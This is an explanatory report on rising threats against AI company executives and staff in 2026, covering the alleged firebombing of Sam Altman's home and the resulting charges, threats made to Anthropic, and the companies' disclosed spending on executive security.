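# Threats against AI executives and the growth of their personal security in 2026

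## What was reported in July 2026

In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and over the following months artificial intelligence (AI) companies reported more threats against their leaders and staff. The companies spent money on executive protection, which includes guards, drivers, home security and secure travel for their leaders. At least one of them, Anthropic, also expanded its threat monitoring, which means searching online posts and other sources for signs that someone may harm the company or its people. This happened during an AI backlash, meaning public opposition to AI companies and their data centers. Nearly all of that opposition is lawful, and most of the people involved only answer polls, object to building projects or join marches.

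On July 15, 2026, the newsletter AI Weekly reported in an alert that AI executives were adding personal security as threats against their companies rose. The alert was a short summary based mostly on a Wall Street Journal article published the same day.

### The Journal's article and what AI Weekly added

*The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) draws on police records and interviews. It opens with a man who came into Anthropic's lobby on April 15 and told a guard that a senior executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. The encounter ended without violence or an arrest. This is an odd case to lead with, because the man said he was giving a warning, and it is unclear from the records, as the reporters describe them, whether he was threatening anyone.

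The police records also showed that officers in San Francisco had responded to several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the people at risk include staff unknown to the public. In one case, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly posted a threat against employees' children. The reporters also found that executives at large and small technology companies were rethinking their security and how they talk about their products to a wary public.

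Anthropic told the Journal that it tracks worrying behavior over time through a "person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. According to the Journal, Anthropic's security staff were already following several of the people involved in incidents that the company reported to police. Investigative reporter Daniel Boguslaw quoted both passages in a September American Prospect article critical of the practice.

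Liferaft, a firm that monitors the web for corporate security departments, counted a sevenfold rise in digital threats against AI executives and data centers between late February and May 2026, according to the account of the Journal's findings in Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). This count is weaker evidence of likely violence than the police records are. A police record establishes that somebody reported a threat and that officers responded, though not whether the person who made the threat meant it. Liferaft's count includes threatening messages and posts whether or not the people who wrote them could or would act on them. Liferaft also sells the monitoring that its figure suggests companies need, which is a reason to ask how it arrived at the figure, though not to dismiss it.

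The text of the article is more careful than its headline. Ellis and her co-authors described a surge in violent rhetoric and threats, but only one "serious attempt at harm". They meant the firebombing, which had not reached trial when they wrote. A week earlier, ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) covered a hearing for the defendant, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. He faces state and federal charges, including attempted murder, and has pleaded not guilty. His public defender told reporters that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack.

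AI Weekly's other source was The Information, a technology news site. Rosenberg's article there, *Silicon Valley Embraces New Breed of Bodyguards After Altman Attack, AI Backlash*, described a boom for security firms, whose rich clients now want guards who are cleverer and better company than those of the past. The industry was already buying more protection before the April attack on Altman. The article's opening scene, in which Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, walks through Manhattan with a phalanx of guards behind him, dates from 2025. According to Il Post, the share of leading technology companies that disclose spending on executive security rose from about 27 percent to nearly 40 percent over the four years to 2025.

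### The companies and the fears about them

OpenAI, based in San Francisco, makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman leads the company and has become the most visible face of the industry, which makes him an obvious target for anger at AI in general. Anthropic, also based in San Francisco, makes the Claude models, and the Journal called it the world's most valuable AI startup. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic and often writes about the dangers of AI. Its president, Daniela Amodei, is also a co-founder who came from OpenAI.

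Negative views of AI are now common. A Quinnipiac University poll of about 1,400 American adults in March found that 55 percent thought AI did society more harm than good. Clubic's *Face aux menaces, les dirigeants de l'IA craignent pour leur vie* (2026), which reported the Journal's story in French, cited that poll alongside the threats. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026), published two months before the Journal's story, cited YouGov polling in which negative views of AI rose from 34 percent to just over 50 percent in three years. Executives at several leading laboratories told Axios that such opinions surprised them and that they thought AI was as inevitable as the internet had been.

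Fear of losing work to AI is one source of the hostility. Il Post noted that leaders of AI companies long presented their systems as a chance to replace people in many kinds of work, and workers who read this may worry before they see any effect on their jobs. The fear is more about the future than about what has happened so far. In a February study by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which Fortune (2026) cited in an article on OpenAI's policy chief, about two-thirds of 6,000 chief executives and other managers reported using AI, but the vast majority had seen little effect on their operations.

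The environmental complaint is more local. Data centers use a great deal of electricity and are large and visible to people living nearby. Clubic listed rising rents in the towns where they are built among the public's grievances. Residents who have never used a chatbot can therefore still object to the companies that make them. Fortune (2026), in an article published six days after the firebombing, also cited the use of AI in war, worries about addiction, and lawsuits that blame chatbots for several deaths, including some teenagers' deaths.

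The companies themselves have helped to spread the fear for human survival. Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills all or nearly all people, for instance because its makers lose control of a system more capable than they are. It is the main concern of a small, committed group of protesters. In March, Futurism reported, protesters marched to the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. One participant, who had earlier held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic, called the most advanced systems an "entirely new class of danger". An earlier Journal report, excerpted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'*, described young people giving up careers to join think tanks, nonprofits and street protest groups in the Bay Area.

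People inside the companies share the concern. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic over it and that two current employees had publicly agreed with him. It also reported earlier high-profile resignations over safety at both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies themselves have at times given the same warning. According to Il Post, their chief executives only recently began to play down the upheaval they used to predict.

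Largely different people hold these fears, though polls group them together. Someone who objects to a data center because of the rent may find talk of extinction absurd. The distinction matters for the April attack because the writings that prosecutors attribute to Moreno-Gama are about extinction, while much of the public's distrust is about work, money and daily life.

### Timeline

The Stop the AI Race march went to the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind four days before the Journal published its investigation, so the marchers could not have been responding to it. Google workers held their rally the day after publication, too late for the article to cover it.

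- April 10: Someone throws an incendiary device at Altman's San Francisco home; police arrest Moreno-Gama, who later pleads not guilty.
- April 12: Two people allegedly fire at the same house from a car; Fortune (2026) reports that it is unclear whether Altman was their target.
- April 15: A man enters Anthropic's lobby and tells a guard that someone is going to kill an executive.
- April 17: Fortune publishes remarks by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, against both utopians and "doomers".
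- May 17: Axios reports on the fall in public opinion of AI.
- July 8: A judge sets August 19 as the date for Moreno-Gama's preliminary hearing.
- July 11: The Stop the AI Race march takes place in San Francisco.
- July 15: The Journal publishes its article, and AI Weekly sends out its alert.
- July 16: Google workers hold a rally.
- August: The San Francisco Standard reports that Anthropic told police about a man's threatening messages to Claude concerning Dario Amodei; the man tells the newspaper he was joking.
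- August: Dario Amodei writes that the public's negative view of AI is at bottom "a crisis of trust", and that warnings from AI leaders are not its main cause.
- Early September: Security guards at OpenAI and Anthropic announce that they have authorized a strike over pay.
- September 9: The American Prospect publishes Boguslaw's article on Anthropic's monitoring of activists.
- September 9: Senator Bernie Sanders, responding to Coxon's resignation, says he will introduce a bill to pause AI development.

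Only the first three entries and the August report to police concern a possible danger to a particular person. The guards' dispute is about wages, although it involves people the companies pay to guard their entrances.

### Four views of the events

The companies say the danger is real and growing, and that after a firebombing it would be negligent to wait for another attack before hiring guards and looking for warning signs. Sceptics see a few isolated acts, some perhaps by people in a mental health crisis, and doubt that angry posts and a handful of police reports amount to a trend. The protesters say that AI itself is the greater danger, and that their peaceful opposition should not be blamed for what a lone attacker does. Critics of corporate monitoring, including Boguslaw, say that a company that tries to find attackers before they act will also end up watching lawful activists and calling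 the police over mere speech.

The companies and the sceptics disagree about how large the threat is, which better counts could in principle settle. The dispute over monitoring would remain, because a company can face a serious threat and still monitor people without good reason.

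## The attacks and threats on record

The April 10 attack on Altman's home has a fuller public record than any other incident of the year because state and federal prosecutors both charged Moreno-Gama over it. Most of the detail comes from *Criminal Complaint* (2026), a sworn statement that FBI agent Villalobos wrote three days after the attack to show probable cause for a federal arrest warrant. It leaves out facts that were not needed for that purpose and gives only the prosecution's side, because the defense had not yet responded.

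### The attack of April 10

Moreno-Gama lived in Spring, a suburb of Houston, Texas, and worked part-time at a pizzeria. Prosecutors allege that he traveled to San Francisco to kill Altman. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), he brought a knife, a gun, ammunition and a list of targets, and acquired several containers of kerosene to carry out the plan.

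He seems to have arrived several days early. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) summarized records that the San Francisco Chronicle had obtained. According to that summary, he checked into a San Francisco hotel on April 6, spent the night of April 8 in Redding, in far northern California, and returned to the hotel on April 9. By June, the authorities had not said why he went to Redding or what he did there.

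Villalobos writes that the accused man threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at about 3:37 a.m. on April 10, setting fire to the top of the driveway gate, and then fled. Security cameras recorded the attack. Nobody was hurt. When the man appeared in court nearly a month later, officials still had not said whether Altman was home that night, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*.

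At about 5:00 a.m. he reached OpenAI's headquarters, on the other side of the city. Cameras there recorded a man striking the glass doors with a chair. Security staff told investigators they heard him say that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Villalobos paraphrases this statement, so the exact words are not on record. Mission Local (2026) reported that police officers recognized and arrested him. They found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a document on him.

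Two days after the attack, according to Maxwell, a housekeeper found a firearm in the suspect's hotel room. He may well have left it behind, since Villalobos's list of what officers took from him at the headquarters includes no gun. At a bail hearing in May, covered in Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, the prosecutor Heather Trevisan said that he wanted either to kill the people in the house or to flush them out and kill them as they left. If he had planned to flush them out, he would presumably have brought the gun and waited, but Villalobos describes him throwing one firebomb and running. The list may be incomplete, and he may have carried the knife. Still, on the published evidence, it is easier to believe that he meant the fire itself to kill.

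Police also considered whether he had help. On April 8 a young woman called the hotel to ask for a late checkout for him, and in June investigators were still trying to identify her. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing of any plan could have made it. The federal complaint accuses no one else. Even if she helped him, he could still be a lone actor in the usual sense of someone who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group.

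### What Moreno-Gama allegedly wrote

The document police found had three parts. Villalobos believes that Moreno-Gama wrote it and emailed a similar version to people at his former college in Texas on the day of the attack.

The first part carried his name and the title "Your Last Warning". In it he allegedly stated that he had killed or tried to kill Altman. He also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to set an example to show that he was sincere. He then listed the names and addresses of people he believed to be AI company chief executives, board members and investors. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) adds that he asked others to join his movement.

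In the second part he discussed the danger of AI to humanity and what he called "our impending extinction". His overall argument appears to be that AI will soon destroy humanity and that killing the people who build and fund it is therefore justified. It is unclear how he got from the danger to the killing, for example whether he thought one chief executive's death would slow the technology down or meant mainly to frighten the others, because Villalobos quotes almost nothing from this part.

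The third part was a letter to Altman in case he survived. Moreno-Gama allegedly told him to take his survival as a sign from God that he should redeem himself. This may be the most useful passage in the document for the prosecution, because it suggests that Moreno-Gama expected Altman might die. The letter also has a religious tone that the published extracts from the other parts lack.

His earlier writing about AI was apparently milder. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, said that he joined its forum on the chat platform Discord about two years before the attack and had no role in the group. He posted about 34 messages there, according to the group's statement in Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*. None explicitly called for violence, though one was flagged as "ambiguous". PauseAI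 has an interest in distancing itself from him, but investigators can check its count against Discord's records. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, also told reporters that he had publicly advocated peaceful measures against the danger of AI. If both accounts are right and he did write the document, he came to favor violence sometime after those posts, and nothing published so far gives the date.

### The state charges

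District Attorney Brooke Jenkins filed eleven counts against him in San Francisco:

- Eight counts concern Altman's home. They are two of attempted murder, one of attempted arson, one of arson of the gate, and four of possessing or setting off an incendiary or destructive device. The most serious of the device counts alleges that he set it off with intent to murder.
- Three counts concern OpenAI's headquarters: attempted arson of an occupied building, possession of a flammable substance, and attempted criminal threats.

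News reports often list eight state charges, which leaves out the counts about the headquarters. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that one of the two counts of attempted murder concerns a security guard at the home rather than Altman. Jenkins said that the state charges carry sentences from 19 years to life in prison.

To convict Moreno-Gama of attempted murder, prosecutors must prove that he meant to kill and took a direct step towards doing so. They need not show that anyone came close to dying, so Altman's absence from the house would not by itself defeat the charge. Jenkins's office alleges that Moreno-Gama meant to kill Altman and anyone else in the house.

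### The federal charges

The federal complaint contains two charges: attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years. It does not include a charge of attempted murder.

The "firearm" in the second charge is the Molotov cocktail, not the gun that the defendant allegedly brought from Texas. Federal law counts an incendiary device as a firearm for registration purposes, and Villalobos cites that definition in the complaint.

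The explosives charge applies only to property used in interstate commerce or in an activity that affects it. Villalobos writes that OpenAI operates in interstate commerce, which clearly helps prosecutors apply the charge to the headquarters. Applying it to a private home is harder. In Jones v. United States (2000), a case about a Molotov cocktail thrown into a house, the Supreme Court held that this statute does not cover a home that its owner uses only to live in. The defense may use that ruling to argue that the statute does not cover the gate, but this argument would not affect the state charges.

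Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported that the U.S. attorney, Craig Missakian, was treating the attack as domestic terrorism. In his published statement, however, Missakian said his office would treat it that way if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama acted to change public policy or to coerce officials. The two federal charges do not require proof of either motive.

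### The defense's account and the hearings

Moreno-Gama first appeared in state court on April 14. Ward, his public defender, told reporters that he had a history of autism and mental illness and had been in "an acute mental health crisis". She called the case "a property crime at best", since nobody was injured, and said that prosecutors were exploiting a vulnerable young man to win the support of a billionaire. His parents said in a statement that they had been trying to get him effective treatment and that he had never been arrested.

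Jenkins replied that the victim's wealth made no difference and that the evidence showed an intent to murder. She also dismissed the idea of a mental health crisis. Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*, which covered the defendant's first federal appearance on May 1, quotes her as seeing "somebody who understood what he believed his mission to be". His federal defender, Jodi Linker, did not ask for his release at that appearance because the state was already holding him, but she reserved the right to ask later.

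Ward pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5. In California insanity is a separate plea, so this one only denies the charges. At her request, the judge also ordered a mental health evaluation.

The two sides argued the matter more fully at the bail hearing later in May. Ward asked Judge Kenneth Wine to release her client without bail or set bail at $10,000. She said her client had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February, two months before the attack, and had more than one diagnosis. A second public defender, Nuha Abusamra, asked whether prosecutors would treat the case the same way if the alleged victim were an ordinary member of the public. Trevisan called the suggestion of special treatment offensive and said only luck had prevented deaths. She pointed to the defendant's weeks of preparation, during which he rented a car, obtained the gun and ammunition and drove from Texas. She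 also complained that the defense had blacked out most of a doctor's report before handing it over. Ward answered that the prosecution was not entitled to more until 30 days before trial.

Wine kept Moreno-Gama in jail, finding clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. Wine cited the long planning as well as the violence. He accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously ill, and said it was extraordinary to throw a firebomb at someone's house, "no matter how incompetently". The ruling did not decide whether Moreno-Gama was guilty. In April, Wine had already ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is released.

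Maxwell reported that by June the defense was seeking mental health diversion, a California procedure in which a judge can suspend a prosecution while the defendant receives treatment, and can dismiss the charges if the treatment succeeds. At the July 8 hearing, the court heard that the defendant had a qualifying diagnosis. Ward then told reporters that the defense was not pursuing diversion for the time being and that he was receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco. She said she expected the facts of the case to come out at the preliminary hearing or later.

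The defense's claim that he was ill is stronger than its claim that this was a property crime. Jenkins said in the spring that she saw no evidence of mental illness, but by July the court had heard of a diagnosis. A diagnosis does not establish what he intended at 3:37 a.m. on April 10, however. California lets a jury consider mental illness when deciding whether a defendant actually formed an intent to kill, and the attempted murder counts will probably depend on that question. The weeks of planning are evidence of intent, though weaker than they may seem, since a person with psychosis can plan carefully for a deluded purpose. The document is stronger evidence, because if he wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, it is hard to argue that he only meant to damage a gate.

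### Where the two cases stand

The judge first scheduled the state preliminary hearing for May 15, then moved it to August 19 after Moreno-Gama asked for more time. At such a hearing, a judge decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. It is unclear what happened on August 19. Lin (2026), in *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year*, wrote on October 29 that Moreno-Gama had pleaded not guilty and mentioned no trial or verdict, which suggests that the state case was still open then.

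Even less is public about the federal case. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson set a preliminary hearing for May 12, and in June Maxwell described the federal charges as pending. Prosecutors normally need a grand jury indictment to try someone for a federal felony, and it is uncertain whether they have obtained one. The May 5 plea covered only the state charges. As far as is publicly known, the charges in both cases remain allegations as of December 2026.

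### The gunfire of April 12

Two days later, there was gunfire near Altman's home, which AI Weekly called a second attack on him. Coverage at the time was similar. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's San Francisco home hit by drive-by shooting* opened by saying that someone had attacked the home again. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire*, Shapiro (2026) cited police as saying that shots had hit the house, but added that it was unclear whether anyone had deliberately targeted it. The headline omits that qualification.

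The police account is much more cautious. The San Francisco Police Department wrote in *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) that officers responded at about 2:56 a.m. to "possible shots fired" and learned that a car carrying two people had driven past a residence around that time. They traced the car to its owner, detained two people in their twenties, and seized three firearms in a search. The department did not mention Altman or say that a bullet had hit any building.

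Officers booked the two for negligent discharge of a firearm, which in California means intentionally firing a gun in a grossly negligent way that could injure or kill someone. Shooting at an inhabited house is a separate, more serious offense, and would have been the obvious one to book them for if detectives had believed they were firing at Altman's home. Fox News (2026) wrote that the two had been "charged", but a booking is only a police decision, and it is unclear whether prosecutors ever filed charges.

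Some details do suggest that the shooting was targeted. According to a police report obtained by the San Francisco Standard, the car passed the property once, then came back and stopped, and the passenger reached out of the window and apparently fired. Security staff heard a shot, and cameras recorded the license plate. SFist (2026) reported that one round was fired. The Standard's report put the shot at 1:40 a.m., more than an hour before the time in the police department's account, and the difference may be the time that officers took to respond. Two passes and a stop are suspicious two days after a firebombing, but they are also consistent with two people firing a gun from a car at random and being on Altman's street by coincidence.

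On the Monday after the shot, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News that the incident had no connection to Altman and that there was no indication that anyone was targeting his home. The company had good reason to take a real threat to its chief executive seriously, and its security staff presumably knew what the cameras had recorded, though it might also have wanted to calm its employees after a frightening weekend. Its statement fits the offense the police chose, and neither the police nor OpenAI has published evidence of a motive involving Altman. The gunfire should therefore not count as a second attack on him unless such evidence appears.

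### Threats against Anthropic and its staff

The known incidents at Anthropic are less serious, and none led to violence. On April 15, a man walked into the lobby with a warning about an executive but stated no grievance. He may have meant it as a threat or believed he knew of a plot. Either way, his words would have alarmed the guard, coming five days after the attack on Altman.

The job applicant who allegedly threatened employees' children, also in April, presented the threats as punishment for the company stealing his work. Lin does not explain what work the applicant meant. He may have meant that the company used his work to train its models, as many writers and artists accuse AI companies of doing, or he may have meant material connected with his application.

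Police classified the posts as a "terroristic threat" and made no arrest. In California, that is an older name for the crime of making criminal threats, which need not involve terrorism. To convict, prosecutors must show that the speaker meant the words as a threat, that they were specific and immediate enough to be taken seriously, and that they put the victim in lasting and reasonable fear. Hostile posts often fail to meet at least one of these requirements, so the lack of an arrest does not mean that police thought the parents had no reason to worry. Jenkins charged Moreno-Gama under the same law, but only with an attempt, for what he allegedly said at OpenAI's headquarters.

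In June, a customer who wanted a refund wrote that he would come to Anthropic's office with his pistol. Of all the cases, this one has the least to do with AI, and it is little evidence of public opposition to it. Any company with millions of customers can expect an occasional threat over a bill, and banks and airlines receive them too. The case is included because the customer named a weapon and a place.

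In the August case, the user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and had Dario Amodei "in his sights", according to a police report that the San Francisco Standard obtained. Anthropic banned his account and went to the police. When the Standard wrote about it in early September, he said he was embarrassed by what he called a joke.

This threat is hard to judge from outside. The man did not send the message to Amodei or post it where Amodei might see it, so it would probably be difficult to prosecute as a criminal threat. But someone planning an attack might well confide in a chatbot before telling anyone else, and police could check his claim to have bought a particular rifle. Lin reports neither an arrest nor any finding about whether the man owned one.

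The companies know of more incidents than the public does. Anthropic said in its S-1, the filing a US company makes with the securities regulator before first selling shares to the public, that it had experienced threats to employee safety and attempts to obtain confidential information by physical or digital means. It gave no dates or numbers. Some of those threats may be the ones described above, and others may never have become public.

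### Other incidents, and the cases side by side

OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat in November 2025, before the attack on Altman. People outside the companies have also been targets. In Indianapolis someone reportedly fired shots at a city councillor's home in connection with a data center. If that motive is right, the case has more to do with local fights over data centers than with the fear of extinction in Moreno-Gama's alleged writings. The councillor also has far less protection than the head of an AI company.

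The table covers the San Francisco incidents described above, from April to August 2026. It is not a complete count of the year's threats, because companies choose which ones to report to the police and reporters learn of only some of those. The latest incident in Lin's article, published at the end of October, is the August chat, but this doesn't show that there were no threats in the autumn.

| Date (2026) | Target | Act | Stated grievance | Injury | Legal outcome |
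|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 10 | Altman and a security guard at his home | A man throws a firebomb, which sets fire to a gate | Danger of human extinction from AI, according to writings attributed to Moreno-Gama | None | State charges including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges; not-guilty plea in state court; no verdict reported by late October |
| April 10 | OpenAI's headquarters and the people inside | A man strikes the doors with a chair and threatens to burn the building down | As above | None | Three further state counts against Moreno-Gama; the federal complaint also covers this incident |
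| April 12 | Unclear; OpenAI said that nothing indicated Altman's home was the target | Possible shot from a car near Altman's home | None known | None | Police book two people for negligent discharge; unclear whether prosecutors filed charges |
| April 15 | An Anthropic executive | A man in the lobby tells a guard that someone will kill the executive | None reported | None | No arrest |
| April | Children of Anthropic employees | Online threats, allegedly by a job applicant | Alleged theft of his work | None reported | Police classify it as a terroristic threat; no arrest |
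| June | Anthropic's office | A customer writes that he will come with his pistol | Wanted a refund | None reported | None reported |
| August | Dario Amodei | A user tells Claude that he has a rifle and has Amodei in his sights | None reported; he later said that he was joking | None reported | Anthropic informs the police and bans the account; no charge reported |

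## How companies protect their executives, and why they say they must

Anthropic made its S-1 public on October 26, 2026, revealing what it spent on protecting its leaders in 2025, the year before the attack on Altman's home. It gave its reasons under risk factors, where companies warn investors about what could go wrong, writing that "heightened public attention on AI has increased physical and informational security risks". Dina (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s 80% pledge is ‘voluntary, revocable’, Anthropic says*, quoted the sentence and checked the security costs against the filing.

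### The companies' case

Companies mainly argue that executives are in danger because of their jobs. In 2025, Anthropic's board found "bona fide business-related, heightened security concerns" linked to the roles of Dario and Daniela Amodei. If a stranger threatens someone for running an AI company, it seems fair for the company to pay for guards, as it would for protection against any other hazard of the work. Shareholders also have a stake, because a company that depends heavily on its founders would suffer if anyone harmed them.

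Anthropic also cites "informational" risks, so its case does not rest only on the threat of violence. A guard who keeps an intruder out of an office protects the company's secrets as well as its staff. This is a weaker reason for guarding an executive's home, though there may be things worth stealing there too.

A company about to sell shares has a legal incentive to list every serious risk it knows of, since investors can sue over one it left out. Its brief mention of threats to employees is therefore good evidence that there were some, but not that the number was growing.

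In an interview for *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent* (Dunham, 2026), James Hamilton, a former FBI agent who founded Hamilton Security Group, said that a firebomb at a home also endangers the executive's family, which is why protection programs extend beyond the office. Dunham also reports that the chief executive of WiseTech Global, an Australian logistics software company that does not develop frontier AI models, received a handwritten threat of violence after the company announced that it would cut nearly 2,000 jobs because of AI. If that case is typical, any executive who announces layoffs and cites AI as the reason could be in danger.

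Corporate security chiefs mostly agree that threats against executives have got worse. In a survey that Reuters reported, 42 percent of security chiefs across several industries had seen a significant increase in threats of violence against executives over the previous two years. Among those at technology companies in the United States, the figure was 66 percent. The Next Web's *Why rising threats against tech executives may signal a deeper crisis* (2026) took the gap as a sign that the problem may be worse in technology. That may be right, but the higher figure covers only American companies, so some of the gap could reflect the country rather than the industry. Security chiefs also have budgets to defend, but they see threats that never reach the police or the press, and few other people can report on those.

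### From a study to a program

A protection program usually begins with an outside firm studying the risks. At Anthropic, according to Dina, a security firm studied the risks to both Amodeis in 2025. The board then considered the study and the growing media attention, and decided that the two executives and their families needed more protection. Companies do not publish such studies because an attacker could use them.

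The filing describes the measures that followed only in general terms, and Lin lists them as personal protection, home surveillance, and private cars with drivers. Anthropic also requires Dario Amodei to use private aircraft for some of his personal travel. The security argument is that a guarded person is hardest to protect in a crowd of strangers, at a place and time that others can find out in advance. At some companies, however, private air travel may be a luxury that is only labeled as security.

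The firms that supply these services often employ former police officers and soldiers. Fortune (2025) reported that the larger firms offer technology executives risk assessments, intelligence monitoring, stronger home security and guards at all hours. The same firm can therefore assess the danger and sell the protection, which gives it a reason to find that the danger is high. It is unclear whether the firm that studied the risks to the Amodeis also provides their guards.

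The board uses language from US tax regulations, which let an executive avoid income tax on the security part of company-provided transport if there is a "bona fide business-oriented security concern". The company has to point to something specific, such as a death threat against the executive or someone in a similar position, rather than a general worry about safety. It also needs either a program that protects the executive around the clock or an independent consultant's study whose recommendations it follows. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) refers to Zuckerberg's "overall security program", another term from the same regulations. The concern may be sincere, but a board also has a financial reason to commission a study and describe its findings in these words, even if the directors had already made up their minds.

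Two of the people Anthropic's program protects sit on the board that approved it. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as a director and Daniela Amodei as the board's chairperson. Neither Dina nor Lin reports whether they took part in the decision. They may well have left the room, as directors commonly do when a board discusses their own pay. Meta has a more formal safeguard, since a committee of only independent directors reviews its pay strategy every year.

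### Why the cost counts as pay

A bodyguard can appear next to a salary in a company's filings because of Item 402 of Regulation S-K, the federal rule on what companies must disclose about executives' pay. *Executive Compensation*, the law firm Cooley's guide to drafting an S-1, explains that the rule governs the filing's pay section. Companies must report salaries, stock and options, as well as perquisites, which are benefits such as a company car or a club membership.

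In 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which receives these filings, explained how to tell a perquisite from a business expense. If an executive needs something to do the job, such as an office or a work laptop, it is a business expense. If it brings a personal benefit, the company must generally report it as a perquisite, even when there was a good business reason to provide it. The SEC gave security at a personal residence and during personal travel as examples. A guard at a chief executive's home serves the company but also benefits the executive personally, so the company must generally disclose the cost to shareholders.

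The same spending can therefore count as a business necessity under tax rules and as pay under disclosure rules, because the two sets of rules apply different tests. This explains why companies stress the business reason in the same place where they report the money as a benefit to the executive.

The published sums probably understate the cost of protection. Guards at an office or on an executive's business trip are closer to ordinary business expenses, so a company may leave their cost out of the pay table. The sums also exclude the protection of ordinary employees, who received some of the threats at Anthropic.

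The disclosure rules apply in full to Anthropic. Cooley notes that a company must add a written discussion and analysis of its pay decisions unless it is a "smaller reporting company" or an "emerging growth company", two categories with lighter duties. Anthropic ticked neither box on the cover of its amended filing. Private companies that have not filed to sell shares to the public have no such duty, so differences in published security spending partly reflect which companies must disclose it.

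### What Anthropic and Meta spent in 2025

Anthropic spent $2,745,874 on Dario Amodei's personal security in 2025 and $1,293,629 on Daniela Amodei's. Dario's personal flights on private aircraft cost another $97,055, bringing the total to about $4.1 million.

Lin compares these sums with Meta's disclosed spending on Zuckerberg. Meta paid about $8.5 million in direct security costs and gave him a $14 million allowance for further protection of himself and his family, or about $22.5 million together. Private aircraft brought the total to $25.1 million.

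| Executive | Security | Private aircraft | Total | Multiple of Dario Amodei's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | $2,745,874 | $97,055 | $2,842,929 | 1 |
| Daniela Amodei, Anthropic | $1,293,629 | None reported | $1,293,629 | 0.46 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | About $22.5 million | About $2.6 million | About $25.1 million | 8.8 |

Excluding aircraft, Meta spent about 8.2 times as much on Zuckerberg's security as Anthropic spent on Dario Amodei's. The ratio depends a good deal on Meta's security allowance, which is a fixed annual sum and does not necessarily match what the guards cost. Counting only direct costs, Meta spent about 3.1 times as much.

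Comparing security costs with salary is a poor way to judge whether the spending is excessive, because founders tend to take small salaries and large amounts of stock. Both Dina and Lin led with this comparison for Dario Amodei, whose security cost 4.2 times his $654,167 salary. That figure is correct, but his total reported pay was $17,958,298, mostly in stock and options, and security made up 15.3 percent of it. The problem is clearest with Zuckerberg, whose security cost about 22.5 million times his salary because Meta pays him $1 a year, with no bonus and no new stock awards.

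Security spending is better compared with a company's size. Meta reported revenue of $200.97 billion for 2025 and spent about one dollar in every 8,000 of that on Zuckerberg's security and flights. Such a small share is only weak evidence of how worried the directors are. Losing a founder would cost the company far more, so a board could justify the spending even if it thought an attack unlikely.

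Anthropic wrote in its filing that its measures are comparable to those at other prominent technology companies, and its spending looks moderate beside theirs. Nvidia's security costs rose fivefold, from $690,000 in 2023 to $3.5 million in 2025, according to Dunham. Meta is the exception, having spent more on Zuckerberg and his family than Google, Apple, Amazon and Netflix spent on security combined.

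Courtney Yu, director of research at Equilar, which analyzes executives' pay, told Dunham that security spending depends more on how visible and controversial a chief executive is than on how large the company is. That fits Zuckerberg, who has been famous for two decades. As Fortune pointed out, he also holds a majority of Meta's votes, so people who resent the company's decisions have good reason to see them as his. If Yu is right, Anthropic's security spending should grow too, since the company and its chief executive are both much better known than they were in 2025.

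Yu added that companies look at what their competitors provide and consider it for their own executives. This makes comparison with other companies a less convincing argument, because if each board justifies its program by pointing to the others, spending can rise across the industry without any new threat. Matching competitors can still be rational, since an attacker who finds one executive well guarded might choose another. But a board needs evidence about its own executives to show that they are in danger.

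### The killing of Brian Thompson

On December 4, 2024, a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a Manhattan sidewalk. Most of the public had never heard of Thompson. Boards had long accepted that someone as famous as Zuckerberg needed guards, but after the killing they had to consider whether an executive could become a target just for leading a company that many people hated.

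According to Equilar, 23.5 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, gave their top executives some form of security benefit in 2021. By 2025 the share was 39.7 percent. The median value of the benefit rose over the same period from about $44,000 to $136,000. Anthropic spent about 20 times that median on Dario Amodei's security, which places him in a small group of heavily protected executives, though the amount is small compared with the spending on Zuckerberg's.

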